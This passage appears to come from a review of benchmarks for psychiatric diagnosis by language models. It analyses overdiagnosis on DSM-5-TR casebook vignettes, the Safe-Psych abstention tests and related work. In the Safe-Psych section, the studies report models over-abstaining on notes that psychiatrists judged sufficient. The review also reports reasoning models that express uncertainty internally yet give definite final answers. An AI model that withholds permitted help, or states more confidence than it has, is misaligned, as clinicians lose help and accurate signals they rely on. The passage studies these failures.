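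With equal weights, Gemma 3 27B scores about a point higher than the 12B version, so the weighting alone explains that reversal. Qwen2.5-32B still beats the 72B version, though by only two points. A hospital choosing between two sizes of the same model would learn more from the Type 2 scores, or from the Type 4 cases with a single-answer prompt, than from the overall score.

### MentaLLaMA and the missing Llama 2 test

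MentaLLaMA is the only specialist model in the ranking, and its two versions came last. The paper attributes this to the model's older Llama 2 base and its training on social media posts. Either could be responsible, but the researchers didn't test Llama 2 itself, so their results can't separate the two effects.

Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built *MentaLLaMA* from the chat versions of Llama 2. They assembled 105,000 examples from ten collections, mostly of Reddit and Twitter posts, and used ChatGPT to write an explanation for each label. Nearly half of the training examples came from one set of Reddit posts with weak labels. The tasks included detecting stress and loneliness and finding the cause of a person's distress. The only disorders among the labels were depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, which left out schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder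 and the eating disorders.

MentaLLaMA had also learned to answer with a label followed by its reasoning, whereas answers on the benchmark must be letters with no explanation. The 7B version may have barely managed this format. Guessing one letter for every case would score 18.4% overall, because a single letter is never enough on Type 3, and MentaLLaMA-7B's published score is 19.7%. (Its four subscores imply 20.7%, a discrepancy the paper doesn't explain.) A score so close to guessing is weak evidence of what the model knows about psychiatry. The 13B version did better, with 52.2% on the complete charts, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.0% on them.

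Specialisation did help MentaLLaMA on tasks closer to its training. Yang and colleagues retrained it without four of the ten collections and tested it on those four. The 13B version beat Llama 2 13B on all of them, by 13 to 45 points on an F1 measure. Even these two models don't quite share a base, because the comparison model appears to be the plain Llama 2, while Yang and colleagues built MentaLLaMA-13B from the chat version.

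Running the chat versions of Llama 2 on the same cases would largely settle whether MentaLLaMA's poor result comes from its old base model or its specialised training. If Llama 2 13B also scored around 23%, the old base would explain most of the poor result. If it scored 35%, the specialised training would have made the model worse at this task. Training Llama 3.1 8B on MentaLLaMA's examples would then show how the same training affects a newer base.

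Newer specialist models may also do better. In *Mental-R1*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning on eight public datasets for assessing stress, anxiety, depression, suicide risk and loneliness. On complex samples, it beat the best existing language model by about 15.6 points. This result makes MentaLLaMA, a model from 2023, a poor stand-in for specialist mental health models in general. It doesn't predict how Mental-R1 would do on *MentalBench*, because those tasks are much closer to MentaLLaMA's than to DSM-5 diagnosis.

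### What synthetic cases gain and lose

Synthetic cases let researchers change one fact and keep the rest of the patient almost the same. The two Type 4 versions of the nurse differ mainly in whether her psychotic symptoms depend on her mood. Hospital records rarely provide such a pair. The method also covers uncommon disorders as fully as common ones, and it puts no patient's privacy at risk, so the researchers could release all the cases. (The release also means that future models may train on them.)

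But the reference diagnosis is the one the writing model was told to portray, and the text doesn't always portray it. One printed Type 3 case is meant to leave both schizophrenia and post-traumatic stress disorder possible, with a traumatic event as the trigger. The man in it believes a colleague is sending him signs of love, and he feels insects under his skin, but his account contains no traumatic event. A model that sensibly left out post-traumatic stress disorder would score 0.

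The clear version of the nurse's case has a different flaw. Her illness began about two months ago, but the DSM-5 requires signs of schizophrenia to last at least six months. The text meets the rule for separating schizophrenia from psychotic depression but not the full criteria for schizophrenia. A few printed examples can't show how common such flaws are among the 24,750 cases.

A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist rated 220 cases from one to five. Their average ratings were 4.83 and 4.87 for realism, and 4.70 and 4.36 for whether the text supported the diagnosis. The ratings for support were most mixed on Type 3 cases, partly because the scale reserved its top score for cases "without ambiguity" and Type 3 cases are meant to be ambiguous. In an earlier version of the paper, the two experts gave the same rating for support in only 55.5% of cases.

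High ratings for realism also apply only to the kind of text in the benchmark. These patients describe all the symptoms the program selected, in fluent English and under 200 words. Nobody can ask them a follow-up question, and none has two disorders that a psychiatrist would diagnose and treat together.

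## The DSM-5-TR casebook test: too many diagnoses per patient

Psychiatric patients often have two or more disorders at once, unlike the patients in MentalDx Bench and *MentalBench*. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) included such patients in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*. They took 106 vignettes from *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*, a teaching book that gives each case author's diagnoses separately from the story. Based on the published percentages, 62 patients have one diagnosis, 43 have two to five, and one has none, for a total of 163 diagnoses.

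Four general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google found about three quarters or more of the 163 diagnoses given by the case authors. They also added between 48 and 133 diagnoses that the case authors had not given. The study tested no medical models, so it can't show whether medical training reduces or increases this overdiagnosis. Accuracy on single-answer benchmarks can't detect this kind of error in either general-purpose or medical models.

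### How the models made and shortened their lists

The team chose one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model each from OpenAI (o3-pro and GPT-4.1) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off). The basic prompt contained the vignette and an instruction to list the DSM-5-TR diagnoses that apply, leaving out incorrect diagnoses and those that were only candidates. Adding extra diagnoses as a hedge therefore went against the instructions.

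The researchers then checked each list in pairs. In a new prompt, they gave the model two of its own diagnoses and asked whether the patient needed both or one was better explained by the other. If the model kept only one, they removed the other and moved on to the next pair. The printed template for this prompt doesn't include the vignette, and each prompt ran without any earlier context, so it is unclear whether the model had access to the case when it made these decisions.

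The scoring was generous because the team ignored specifiers (details such as severity) and merged all neurocognitive disorders into two groups, delirium and everything else. Google's content filter blocked two vignettes, and the team counted these as empty lists of diagnoses, which may have lowered the sensitivity of Google's models by a point or two.

### Diagnoses found and diagnoses added

Sensitivity drops when a model misses one of the case authors' diagnoses, and positive predictive value drops when it adds one of its own:

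$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{right} + \text{missed}} \qquad \text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong}}$$

With the basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 257 diagnoses, of which 124 were right and 133 were wrong. It missed 39 of the 163 correct diagnoses. Its sensitivity was therefore 0.76 (124/163), and its positive predictive value was 0.48 (124/257). By comparison, o3-pro gave 183 diagnoses, of which 48 were wrong. Its sensitivity was 0.83 (135/163), and its positive predictive value was 0.74 (135/183).

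| Model | Prompt | Diagnoses given | Right | Wrong | Missed | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Basic | 257 | 124 | 133 | 39 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | With pairwise check | 200 | 121 | 79 | 42 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Basic | 213 | 127 | 86 | 36 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | With pairwise check | 188 | 121 | 67 | 42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
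| GPT-4.1 | Basic | 233 | 125 | 108 | 38 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | With pairwise check | 192 | 120 | 72 | 43 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| o3-pro | Basic | 183 | 135 | 48 | 28 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| o3-pro | With pairwise check | 166 | 126 | 40 | 37 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The last two columns are calculated from all patients' diagnoses pooled together. Sarma and colleagues instead calculated both measures for each patient and averaged them, which gave sensitivities from 0.73 to 0.82 and positive predictive values from 0.53 to 0.78. Averaging gives every patient equal weight, so one long list of wrong diagnoses lowers the positive predictive value less. This is why Flash's is 0.53 in the paper and 0.48 here.

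However the scores are calculated, the models differ much more in how many wrong diagnoses they add than in how many correct ones they find. With the basic prompt, o3-pro found 11 more of the authors' diagnoses than Flash and gave 85 fewer wrong ones. A score that counted only correct diagnoses would put the two models seven points apart and omit the larger difference in wrong ones. In the statistical tests, company, model type and prompt had no significant effect on sensitivity, but reasoning models and the pairwise check both had significantly higher positive predictive values.

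Other ways of scoring can also hide overdiagnosis. *ChatGPT produces accurate psychiatric diagnoses from case vignettes, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study that graded ChatGPT's responses to 100 psychiatric vignettes. The responses got the top grade in 61 cases and the next grade in 31, and none contained a diagnostic error. The absence of errors would be surprising if the graders had marked every unlisted diagnosis as wrong, although the cases and models differ from those in the casebook test.

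A diagnosis counts as wrong here if the case author didn't list it, which is a strict standard. Clinicians can disagree about how many disorders a patient has, so a second psychiatrist reading the casebook would surely add some diagnoses too, and nobody has measured how many. But o3-pro added 48 for the same vignettes, so disputed cases probably don't account for most of Flash's 133.

#### Whether the problem is limited to these models

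The same group's pilot, *Comparing the Psychiatric Diagnostic Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues), used 28 of the casebook's vignettes and included two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. The five models without reasoning training had sensitivities of 71% to 75% and positive predictive values of 50% to 65%, with no significant difference between them. Two reasoning models had positive predictive values of 70% to 72%. With so few vignettes, the pilot could easily have missed real differences between models, but it gives no sign that open-weight models avoid excess diagnoses. On the clear cases in *MentalBench*, open-weight models made more extra diagnoses than the closed models did.

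Reasoning may not fully explain the better lists, because GPT-4.1 and o3-pro are different models, as are Flash and Pro. Running Flash with reasoning on and off would have been a cleaner test. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In an earlier abstract, Sarma and colleagues reported that reasoning helped OpenAI's models significantly more than Google's, but they no longer found this in the published paper, which uses a different statistical model.

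All four models in the main study date from 2025. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer one, GPT-5.6, in general medicine by having it interview simulated patients with respiratory illnesses. The prompt said that more than one diagnosis might be present. When the patient had only one, GPT-5.6 gave two or more in 42% of consultations. The rate was no lower when it was given the full record, at 45%.

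*CLIMB* also shows how a lenient score can mislead. Across six models, a score that gives credit for naming at least one of a patient's conditions rose with the number of conditions, because there were more possible correct answers. But the share of cases in which a model named every condition and no others fell almost to zero.

### What the pairwise check removed

The check works by deleting diagnoses, so its value depends on which ones it deletes. It removed 54 wrong diagnoses and three right ones from Flash's lists, 36 wrong and five right from GPT-4.1's, and 19 wrong and six right from Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But from o3-pro's lists it removed eight wrong diagnoses and nine right ones.

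Sarma and colleagues describe o3-pro with the check as the best performer overall. It has the highest positive predictive value, but F1, which combines that measure with sensitivity, is slightly higher without the check (0.78 against 0.77 on the pooled counts), a difference far too small to show which is better. I'd still hesitate to add the check to a model whose first list is already fairly short, since here it removed as many correct diagnoses as incorrect ones. They found no significant interaction between model type and the check, though they may have had too few cases to detect one.

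### The patient with no diagnosis

The case author gave no diagnosis in one of the 106 vignettes, but every model gave at least one. Sensitivity is undefined for this case because there is no diagnosis to detect, and the team set it to 0 for all models.

An empty list would have contradicted the prompt, which described the patient as having "one or more psychiatric DSM-5-TR diagnoses". The pairwise check couldn't correct the mistake either, because it needs two diagnoses to compare and always leaves at least one. One case under these conditions is weak evidence of how often a model would diagnose a healthy person if the prompt allowed it to answer "none".

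Models can also underdiagnose. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compared models with mental health professionals on first-person accounts and personality disorders, and included "healthy" as a possible label. GPT-4o wrongly chose that label ten times, and GPT-4.1, which gave 108 wrong diagnoses on the casebook, did so five times. The materials were very different, so the prompt alone can't explain the contrast, but overdiagnosis doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of a model.

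A fairer test would mix many people without a disorder into the cases and offer "no diagnosis" as an answer. (Declining to diagnose because the information is insufficient is a separate skill, which the Safe-Psych benchmark tests.)

### Could the models have memorised the casebook?

Any benchmark made from a published textbook risks contamination. Sarma and colleagues tested for it by cutting off each vignette at two separate points, after the third sentence and at the midpoint. Each time, they asked each model to write the next two or three sentences exactly as in the original or, if it didn't recognise the text, to invent a plausible continuation.

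No model reproduced any sentence exactly. Overlap was also low on two measures that run from 0 to 1. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, averaged between 0.11 and 0.15. BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words, averaged about 0.01. Some overlap is unavoidable when two passages describe the same patient, so these values do not suggest that the models were reciting memorized text.

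The test can't rule out other kinds of memory. A model might have learned a patient's diagnosis from the book without being able to recite the story, or its developer might have trained it not to reproduce copyrighted text. A more revealing test would show the model only the opening sentences of a case, too few to support a diagnosis, and check whether it still names the right disorder. New vignettes, which the team suggests for future work, would avoid the problem.

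Sarma and colleagues argue that their comparisons would be useful even if the models were trained on the book. This is convincing for the pairwise check, where the same model appears on both sides. It is less convincing for comparisons between companies, because one company's training data might include the book but not another's. A model that had memorized the answers should have added fewer wrong diagnoses, so contamination would make overdiagnosis look like a smaller problem than it is.

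### Expert-written decision trees

The group had already tried a remedy that took more work. In *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) started with decision trees from the *DSM-5-TR Handbook of Differential Diagnosis*, a guide that helps clinicians rule disorders in or out. They turned the trees into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted for a certain time. The model answered each question from the vignette, and its answers determined the path to a diagnosis.

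Dolan (2026) reports in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* that the study tested three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on 93 vignettes. The team refined the questions on some of the vignettes and tested them on the rest. Refinement mattered because the models misread some clinical language. For example, they confused substance use with the side effects of medicines and misinterpreted "ego-dystonic", a term for thoughts that feel foreign to the person who has them.

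When GPT-4o diagnosed directly, its sensitivity was 76.7% and its positive predictive value was 40.4%, or about three wrong diagnoses for every two right ones. With the trees, its positive predictive value rose to 65.3%, or about one wrong diagnosis for every two right ones, while its sensitivity fell to 70.9%. That drop was not statistically significant, but sensitivity fell significantly in four of the six experiments. Using the trees therefore usually means missing more real disorders but making far fewer false diagnoses.

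It is unclear whether newer models still need the trees. In the later study, o3-pro had an average positive predictive value of 0.76 with only the basic prompt. This was higher than GPT-4o's value with the trees, but the two models were tested on different selections of cases. The trees also let a psychiatrist follow the answers and see where the path went wrong.

### Why good results on patients don't carry over to screening

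Nearly everyone in the casebook has a disorder. In screening, where a clinic or an app tests people who mostly don't have the disorder in question, false alarms have many more chances to occur. Their number depends on specificity, the share of people *without* the disorder whom the test correctly calls negative. If $s$ is sensitivity, $c$ is specificity and $p$ is the base rate (the share of people tested who have the disorder), then

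$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

Take a model with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity for one disorder, and give it 1,000 people:

| | Half have the disorder | 2% have the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disorder | 500 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 400 | 16 |
| People without the disorder | 500 | 980 |
| False positive results | 25 | 49 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 400/425 = 94% | 16/65 = 25% |

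The model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both columns, and only the base rate differs. At the 2% base rate, finding every case would raise the share of positive results that are correct to only 29%. Increasing specificity from 95% to 99% instead would raise it to 62%. A developer who wants a useful screening tool should therefore work mainly on reducing false positives, which benchmarks that count only correctly detected cases don't measure.

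A specificity of 95% may be too optimistic. Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, pooled four estimates for GPT-4 on depression, anxiety, PTSD and suicide risk. Sensitivity was 83% and specificity 77%, though both are very uncertain (the 95% interval for specificity is 52% to 91%). With those central values and a 2% base rate, only about 7% of positive results would be correct. GPT-3.5 had a pooled specificity of 96%, so low specificity isn't inevitable.

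The casebook study can't be used to estimate specificity, because it includes only one person without a diagnosis. The sensitivity it found may not hold in a clinic either, because the vignettes were written for teaching and include more complete information than clinicians usually have. Sarma told Dolan that he would expect performance to be "much worse in the real world".

Plain accuracy has the opposite weakness when a disorder is uncommon, because a model can score well by almost never diagnosing it. Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, gave five models interviews with 555 adults about stressful experiences and compared their yes-or-no answers with diagnoses from structured clinical interviews. GPT-4.1 Mini had the best accuracy on all three specific conditions:

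| Condition | Share of adults who had it (%) | Accuracy of always answering "no" (%) | Accuracy of GPT-4.1 Mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 27.0 | 73.0 | 72 |
| Depression | 14.6 | 85.4 | 86 |
| PTSD | 22.5 | 77.5 | 81 |

The best model's accuracy for depression was 86%, but a program that always gave the more common answer would get 85%. The task was hard because the interviewers hadn't asked about symptoms directly. Still, without the base rate, a reader couldn't tell how little the model had gained.

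A screening test with many false alarms can still be worth using. In the 2% example, a positive result raises a person's chance of having the disorder from one in 50 to one in four, and fewer than one in 200 people with a negative result have it. A positive result is therefore a reasonable basis for offering a proper assessment, though not for giving a diagnosis. Psychiatry already uses questionnaires this way. Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When conviction outpaces evidence*, cite a positive predictive value of about 12% to 22% for a standard adult ADHD questionnaire in primary care.

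Chatbots don't always distinguish screening from diagnosis. Qin and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users who reported a positive online ADHD screen and grew more convinced that they had the disorder. After the user mentioned the screen, ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5 Instant) maintained the distinction in 94.3% of its responses, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 88.0%, and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 75.0%.

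## Safe-Psych: diagnosing before there is enough information

On MentalDx Bench, a model that declines to diagnose scores the same as one that gives a wrong diagnosis. But some real records don't support any diagnosis, and a psychiatrist then asks for more information or puts off the decision. Presacan and colleagues built Safe-Psych, the benchmark made from Romanian hospital notes, to test whether language models do the same.

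Most of the nine models diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes psychiatrists had judged insufficient, even when the prompt told them to abstain in such cases. The more cautious models also withheld a diagnosis from many patients whose notes were sufficient. Both medical models did badly, and Presacan and colleagues conclude that medical specialisation doesn't help. That fits the two models tested, but the study provides little evidence about what their medical training changed.

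### How a model reads a note

Safe-Psych started with over 100,000 notes from 2010 to 2025. It kept adult psychiatric admissions with enough clinical detail, sorted about 6,000 candidates by length and took the first 1,100. Removing notes that might have identified a patient left 1,048.

Each note has three to five sections in a fixed order: presenting symptoms, psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, the psychologist's examination, and other relevant diagnoses such as epilepsy. When the two psychiatrists judged a note sufficient for a diagnosis, they also marked the earliest section at which a doctor could have made it. They chose the same section in 94.1% of the notes that both considered sufficient. When they differed, the team used the earlier one.

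The paper prints one note, about a woman aged 48 to 57, without the psychiatrists' verdict. The table shows what a model should do if they had marked the fourth section as the first sufficient one for a diagnosis, and if they had judged the whole note insufficient.

| Section | What it adds | If section 4 is sufficient | If the note is insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Presenting symptoms | Agitation, verbal aggression, apparent hallucinations, delusions of persecution | Ask | Ask |
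| 2. Psychiatric history | Earlier psychiatric illness; symptoms began after she stopped treatment | Ask | Ask |
| 3. Psychiatrist's examination | Fast and partly incoherent thinking, irritability, insomnia, confusion about the date | Ask | Ask |
| 4. Psychologist's examination | Lasting delusions of persecution and grandeur, apathy, social withdrawal, very poor functioning | Diagnose | Abstain |

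If a model answers "paranoid schizophrenia" after the first section, the test ends there. The answer may be right, but the agitation, fast thinking and irritability could also come from mania with psychotic symptoms. The apathy and withdrawal that point towards schizophrenia appear only in the fourth section.

If the model requests more information, it receives the next section, whatever its question was. For example, if it asks how long the woman has been ill and what treatment she stopped, the second section contains neither answer, because the team removed most of the history to protect patients' privacy. Safe-Psych therefore measures whether a model requests more information, but not whether its questions are good.

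### Under-abstention and over-abstention

A model can make two opposite mistakes at the end of a note. It can diagnose when the psychiatrists judged the information insufficient, or abstain when they judged it sufficient:

$$\text{under-abstention} = \frac{\text{insufficient notes that the model diagnoses}}{\text{all insufficient notes}}$$

$$\text{over-abstention} = \frac{\text{sufficient notes on which the model abstains}}{\text{all sufficient notes}}$$

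In the main test, each model received the whole note at once and was told to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient. The team ran four of the models five times each and published their exact averages. The last column below is the share of sufficient notes that a model diagnosed, multiplied by its accuracy on those notes.

| Model | Under-abstention (%) | Over-abstention (%) | Correct three-character code when it diagnosed (%) | Sufficient notes given the correct code (%) |
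|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 14.5 | 60.0 | 51 |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking off) | 69.0 | 20.7 | 47.7 | 38 |
| Med42-8B | 91.6 | 4.8 | 40.5 | 39 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 24.0 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 22 |

Mistral made the fewest unsupported diagnoses, but it also correctly diagnosed the fewest patients. Among the other five models, Gemma 3 27B failed to abstain most often, giving a diagnosis for over 90% of the notes that had too little information to support one.

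The under-abstention rates are based on few patients. Only 9% of the notes had too little information for a diagnosis, and the published percentages are consistent with 95 such notes. A rate of 70% on 95 notes has a standard error of 4.7 points. The published 95% interval for GPT-5.4, from 68.3% to 71.9%, is much narrower than this standard error implies because it reflects only how much the model's answers varied across repeated readings of the same notes. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B are therefore indistinguishable on this measure, while Med42's rate is clearly higher than both.

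Some of the over-abstention may be defensible. The two psychiatrists disagreed about whether about 100 of the notes were sufficient, and a senior psychiatrist decided those cases. The first two had agreed that about 9% of all the notes were insufficient, and the final share is also 9%, so the senior psychiatrist apparently judged nearly all the disputed notes sufficient. GPT-5.4 abstained on about 138 notes labeled sufficient per run. If many of those were disputed, one of the first two psychiatrists had also judged them insufficient.

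### A cautious model isn't necessarily a discerning one

A model can lower its under-abstention simply by abstaining more often. If it abstained on half of all notes at random, both error rates would be 50%. A better test is how much more often a model withholds a diagnosis when the note is insufficient:

| Model | Withheld on insufficient notes (%) | Withheld on sufficient notes (%) | Difference (points) |
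|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 76.0 | 58.3 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.9 | 14.5 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.0 | 20.7 | 10 |
| Med42-8B | 8.4 | 4.8 | 4 |

Mistral and GPT-5.4 separated the two kinds of note about equally well, although they look like opposites in the published results. They differ mainly in how readily they abstain. Med42's four-point difference could be due to chance.

Presacan and colleagues conclude that skill at diagnosis doesn't ensure good judgement about when to diagnose. GPT-5.4's 70% under-abstention supports that. Still, the two models with the highest accuracy here also have the largest differences, so the two skills may be related, though four models are too few to tell.

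None of the four models distinguishes sufficient from insufficient notes well enough to be relied on. Because few notes are insufficient, even a modest rate of abstention on the rest produces many unnecessary abstentions. GPT-5.4 abstained correctly on about 28 notes per run and unnecessarily on about 138, so the psychiatrists agreed with only about one in six of its abstentions.

The prompt's wording may explain part of this. It instructed models to abstain if the evidence was "consistent with multiple plausible diagnoses", which is true of many psychiatric notes. The psychiatrists only had to decide whether there was enough information to support a diagnosis. A model that took the prompt literally would abstain more often than they did, and Mistral may have taken it literally.

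A model can also have good reason to abstain when the note contains enough information for a psychiatrist to make the diagnosis, because the model may be unable to work it out. Safe-Psych counts this as an error. Such failures are likely to be common, since GPT-5.4's full diagnostic code was correct in only 40.5% of the cases it diagnosed.

The scoring is also strict about tentative answers. It counts a "provisional diagnosis" as a diagnosis. It also counts "unspecified depressive disorder" with a comment that the data can't establish its severity, although many doctors would consider that answer appropriately cautious.

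### Which models ask for more

The team also showed the notes one section at a time, with a prompt that requested a diagnosis and mentioned that more information might follow. It didn't invite questions. At the first section, where the psychiatrists' labels usually called for more information, the models behaved very differently:

- Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral asked for more in over half of the cases that needed it.
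- GPT-5.4 asked in about a quarter.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash and Med42 asked in fewer than 10%.

Presacan and colleagues call this prompt neutral, but a model that asks a question instead of diagnosing departs from its instructions. The low rates may therefore partly reflect models following instructions. They still matter for hospitals, because a busy doctor who pastes in an admission note and types "diagnosis?" gives much the same instruction.

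A model that asks questions early may not abstain at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 often asked for more information unprompted. But when the team explicitly invited models to ask questions or abstain, it was among those that usually gave a diagnosis even though the notes were insufficient. It seems more likely to ask for missing information than to withhold a diagnosis when no more is available.

### What an early diagnosis costs

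When not invited to ask or abstain, the models made the vast majority of their diagnoses before the section that the psychiatrists had marked. Inviting them to do so greatly reduced these premature diagnoses and increased the number made at the marked section, but it also left many patients without a diagnosis.

Diagnoses made on time were more accurate than premature ones at all three levels, from the full code to the broad group. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of waiting if the patients diagnosed on time were also easier to diagnose. But the models were also less accurate when they read the same notes in sections instead of whole, and differences between patients can't easily explain that drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate model on whole notes, lost the most accuracy, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost less.

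The selection of notes probably makes early diagnosis look safer than it is. The team excluded admissions with inconsistent admission and discharge diagnoses, which would remove many patients whose doctors changed their minds. The psychiatrists also read the whole note before marking the earliest sufficient section, and hindsight can make early clues look more decisive than they were.

Safe-Psych treats a first diagnosis as final. Doctors at the Romanian hospital recorded one diagnosis at admission and another at discharge, so naming a likely disorder early is ordinary practice there. An early diagnosis does the most harm when it stops the doctor from looking further or leads to the wrong treatment, but Safe-Psych can't show how often a model would revise its first answer.

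### MedGemma against Gemma 3

MedGemma-27B is the only medical model that Safe-Psych tests alongside its base model, Gemma 3 27B. Testing both is useful because the earlier benchmarks each included one without the other: MentalDx Bench tested MedGemma, and *MentalBench* tested Gemma 3.

The paper plots the results for this pair but gives no exact rates, and its description supports only a limited comparison:

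| Measure | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Under-abstention, whole notes | Highest of the nine, over 90% | High |
| Final decision when reading in sections | Usually diagnosed insufficient notes | Usually diagnosed insufficient notes |
| Asking for more at the first section | Not described | Low |
| Diagnostic accuracy | Not described | Among the lowest |

Gemma 3 had the highest under-abstention of all the models, so MedGemma was no worse than its base model on the measure that matters most for safety, and may have been slightly better. However, the test could hardly have shown harm from medical training, because Gemma 3 abstained on at most nine of the 95 notes with insufficient information, which left MedGemma little room to do worse.

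MedGemma's low accuracy doesn't show that medical training failed either. It ranked below models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which differ from it in many ways besides medical training. The relevant comparison, with Gemma 3, is missing from the written results. The team has released the notes and code to researchers, so someone could publish this comparison patient by patient without collecting new data.

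Med42-8B's results are even harder to interpret because Safe-Psych didn't test its base model, Llama 3 8B. (The paper includes a later version, Llama 3.1 8B, but as a candidate judge model.) Med42 is also much smaller than most of the other models, which could explain its low accuracy. Its size is less likely to explain its readiness to diagnose, because the even smaller Gemma 3 4B was one of the more cautious models when it read the notes in sections.

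Both medical models diagnosed most of the patients they should have left undiagnosed, so medical training does not guarantee caution. A hospital shouldn't assume that a medical model will recognise an incomplete record. It is still unclear whether medical training makes a model better or worse at this.

### Translation, scoring and a single hospital

All the notes come from one hospital, and about 77% of the patients are women, though the team doesn't know why. A language model translated the notes from Romanian into English. The team checked the result by translating it back, and the meaning was well preserved (0.889 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality where 1 is best). Only three notes had lost a test score, and the team corrected them. But translation can change words that express doubt, such as "possibly" or "appears to", and the models may rely on these to recognise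 uncertainty.

As the judge model, GPT-5.4 classified every answer, including its own, as diagnosing, asking or abstaining. Its macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the three actions) was 0.84 against the majority view of three human annotators on 149 answers. That sample was chosen to include many borderline answers, so GPT-5.4 probably made fewer mistakes on ordinary ones. Its errors could change the order of models with similar scores but couldn't explain the gap between Mistral's 24% and Med42's 92%.

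Label noise affects the accuracy figures much more than the abstention rates. For three-character codes, agreement between the psychiatrists was 81.0%, and GPT-5.4 was right in 60.0% of the cases it diagnosed. The gap was much smaller for broad groups, with 89.5% agreement and 85.8% accuracy.

### The same weakness outside psychiatry

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable. The models did worst on MediQ, a medical set, where they almost never abstained when they should have. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

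In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, a clean comparison that Safe-Psych mostly lacks. Abstention was 24% lower on average after the reasoning training. The reasoning models' intermediate steps often expressed uncertainty, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. If the same happens with psychiatric notes, some of the under-abstention in Safe-Psych is a failure to express uncertainty in the answer rather than a failure to detect it, but Presacan and colleagues couldn't separate the two.

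Safe-Psych's own test of reasoning was inconclusive. When reading in sections, Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed 24.2% of the insufficient notes (23 of 95 patients) with thinking off, 18.9% (18) with a short thinking budget and 23.2% (22) with a longer one. Differences this small could easily be chance. Over-abstention was 71.4% with the longer budget and similarly high with the short one.

The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on prompts. In AbstentionBench, a prompt describing when to abstain led to more correct abstentions without many more unnecessary ones. In Safe-Psych, a prompt that allowed abstention led to many unnecessary ones. Part of the difference may come from how common unanswerable cases are. Three of the AbstentionBench sets pair each question with an unanswerable copy, so half the questions are unanswerable. If GPT-5.4 had the same error rates on that mix as on Safe-Psych,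 two thirds of its abstentions would be correct, instead of one in six.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed key facts from medical exam questions and added an option to abstain. Human annotators judged that abstaining was right for 77.6% of a sample of the altered questions. The model abstained on only 13.2% of the questions where abstaining was right, and 71.4% of its abstentions were correct. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily.

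The numbers don't support that conclusion. If 77.6% of the questions call for abstention, a model that abstained at random would be right in 77.6% of its abstentions on average, which is more than 71.4%. The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, in which the model abstained on five of the 38 where it should have and two of the 11 where it shouldn't have. With so small a sample, there is no evidence that the model could recognize which questions called for abstention.

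Machcha and colleagues also found that offering the option to abstain raised the models' measured uncertainty far more than removing the key facts did. This resembles the Safe-Psych results, where a model's willingness to abstain depended heavily on the prompt and only modestly on the note. (Some of the increase may be automatic, because the measure counts how many answer options remain plausible, and the abstain option adds one.)

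Training data may be part of the cause. Exam questions and benchmark cases nearly always have an answer, so a model trained on them gets little practice in withholding one. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one open model through its training and found that learning from example answers made it worse at abstaining when a question lacked essential details. They suggest adding more such questions to the training examples. Developers of psychiatric models could do this, but MentalSeek-Dx, for one, was trained only on records rewritten to support a diagnosis.

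Other researchers add a check outside the model. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes one system that uses a database of medical knowledge to score whether there is enough evidence, and another that turns missing information into follow-up questions. According to the paper, such systems either need extra resources or rely on cut-offs with no guaranteed error rate.

### How often current models guess

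For the newest models, the nearest evidence is a test of general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from a company that independently compares AI models, asks factual questions in fields that include health and law, and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know:

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{unattempted answers}}$$

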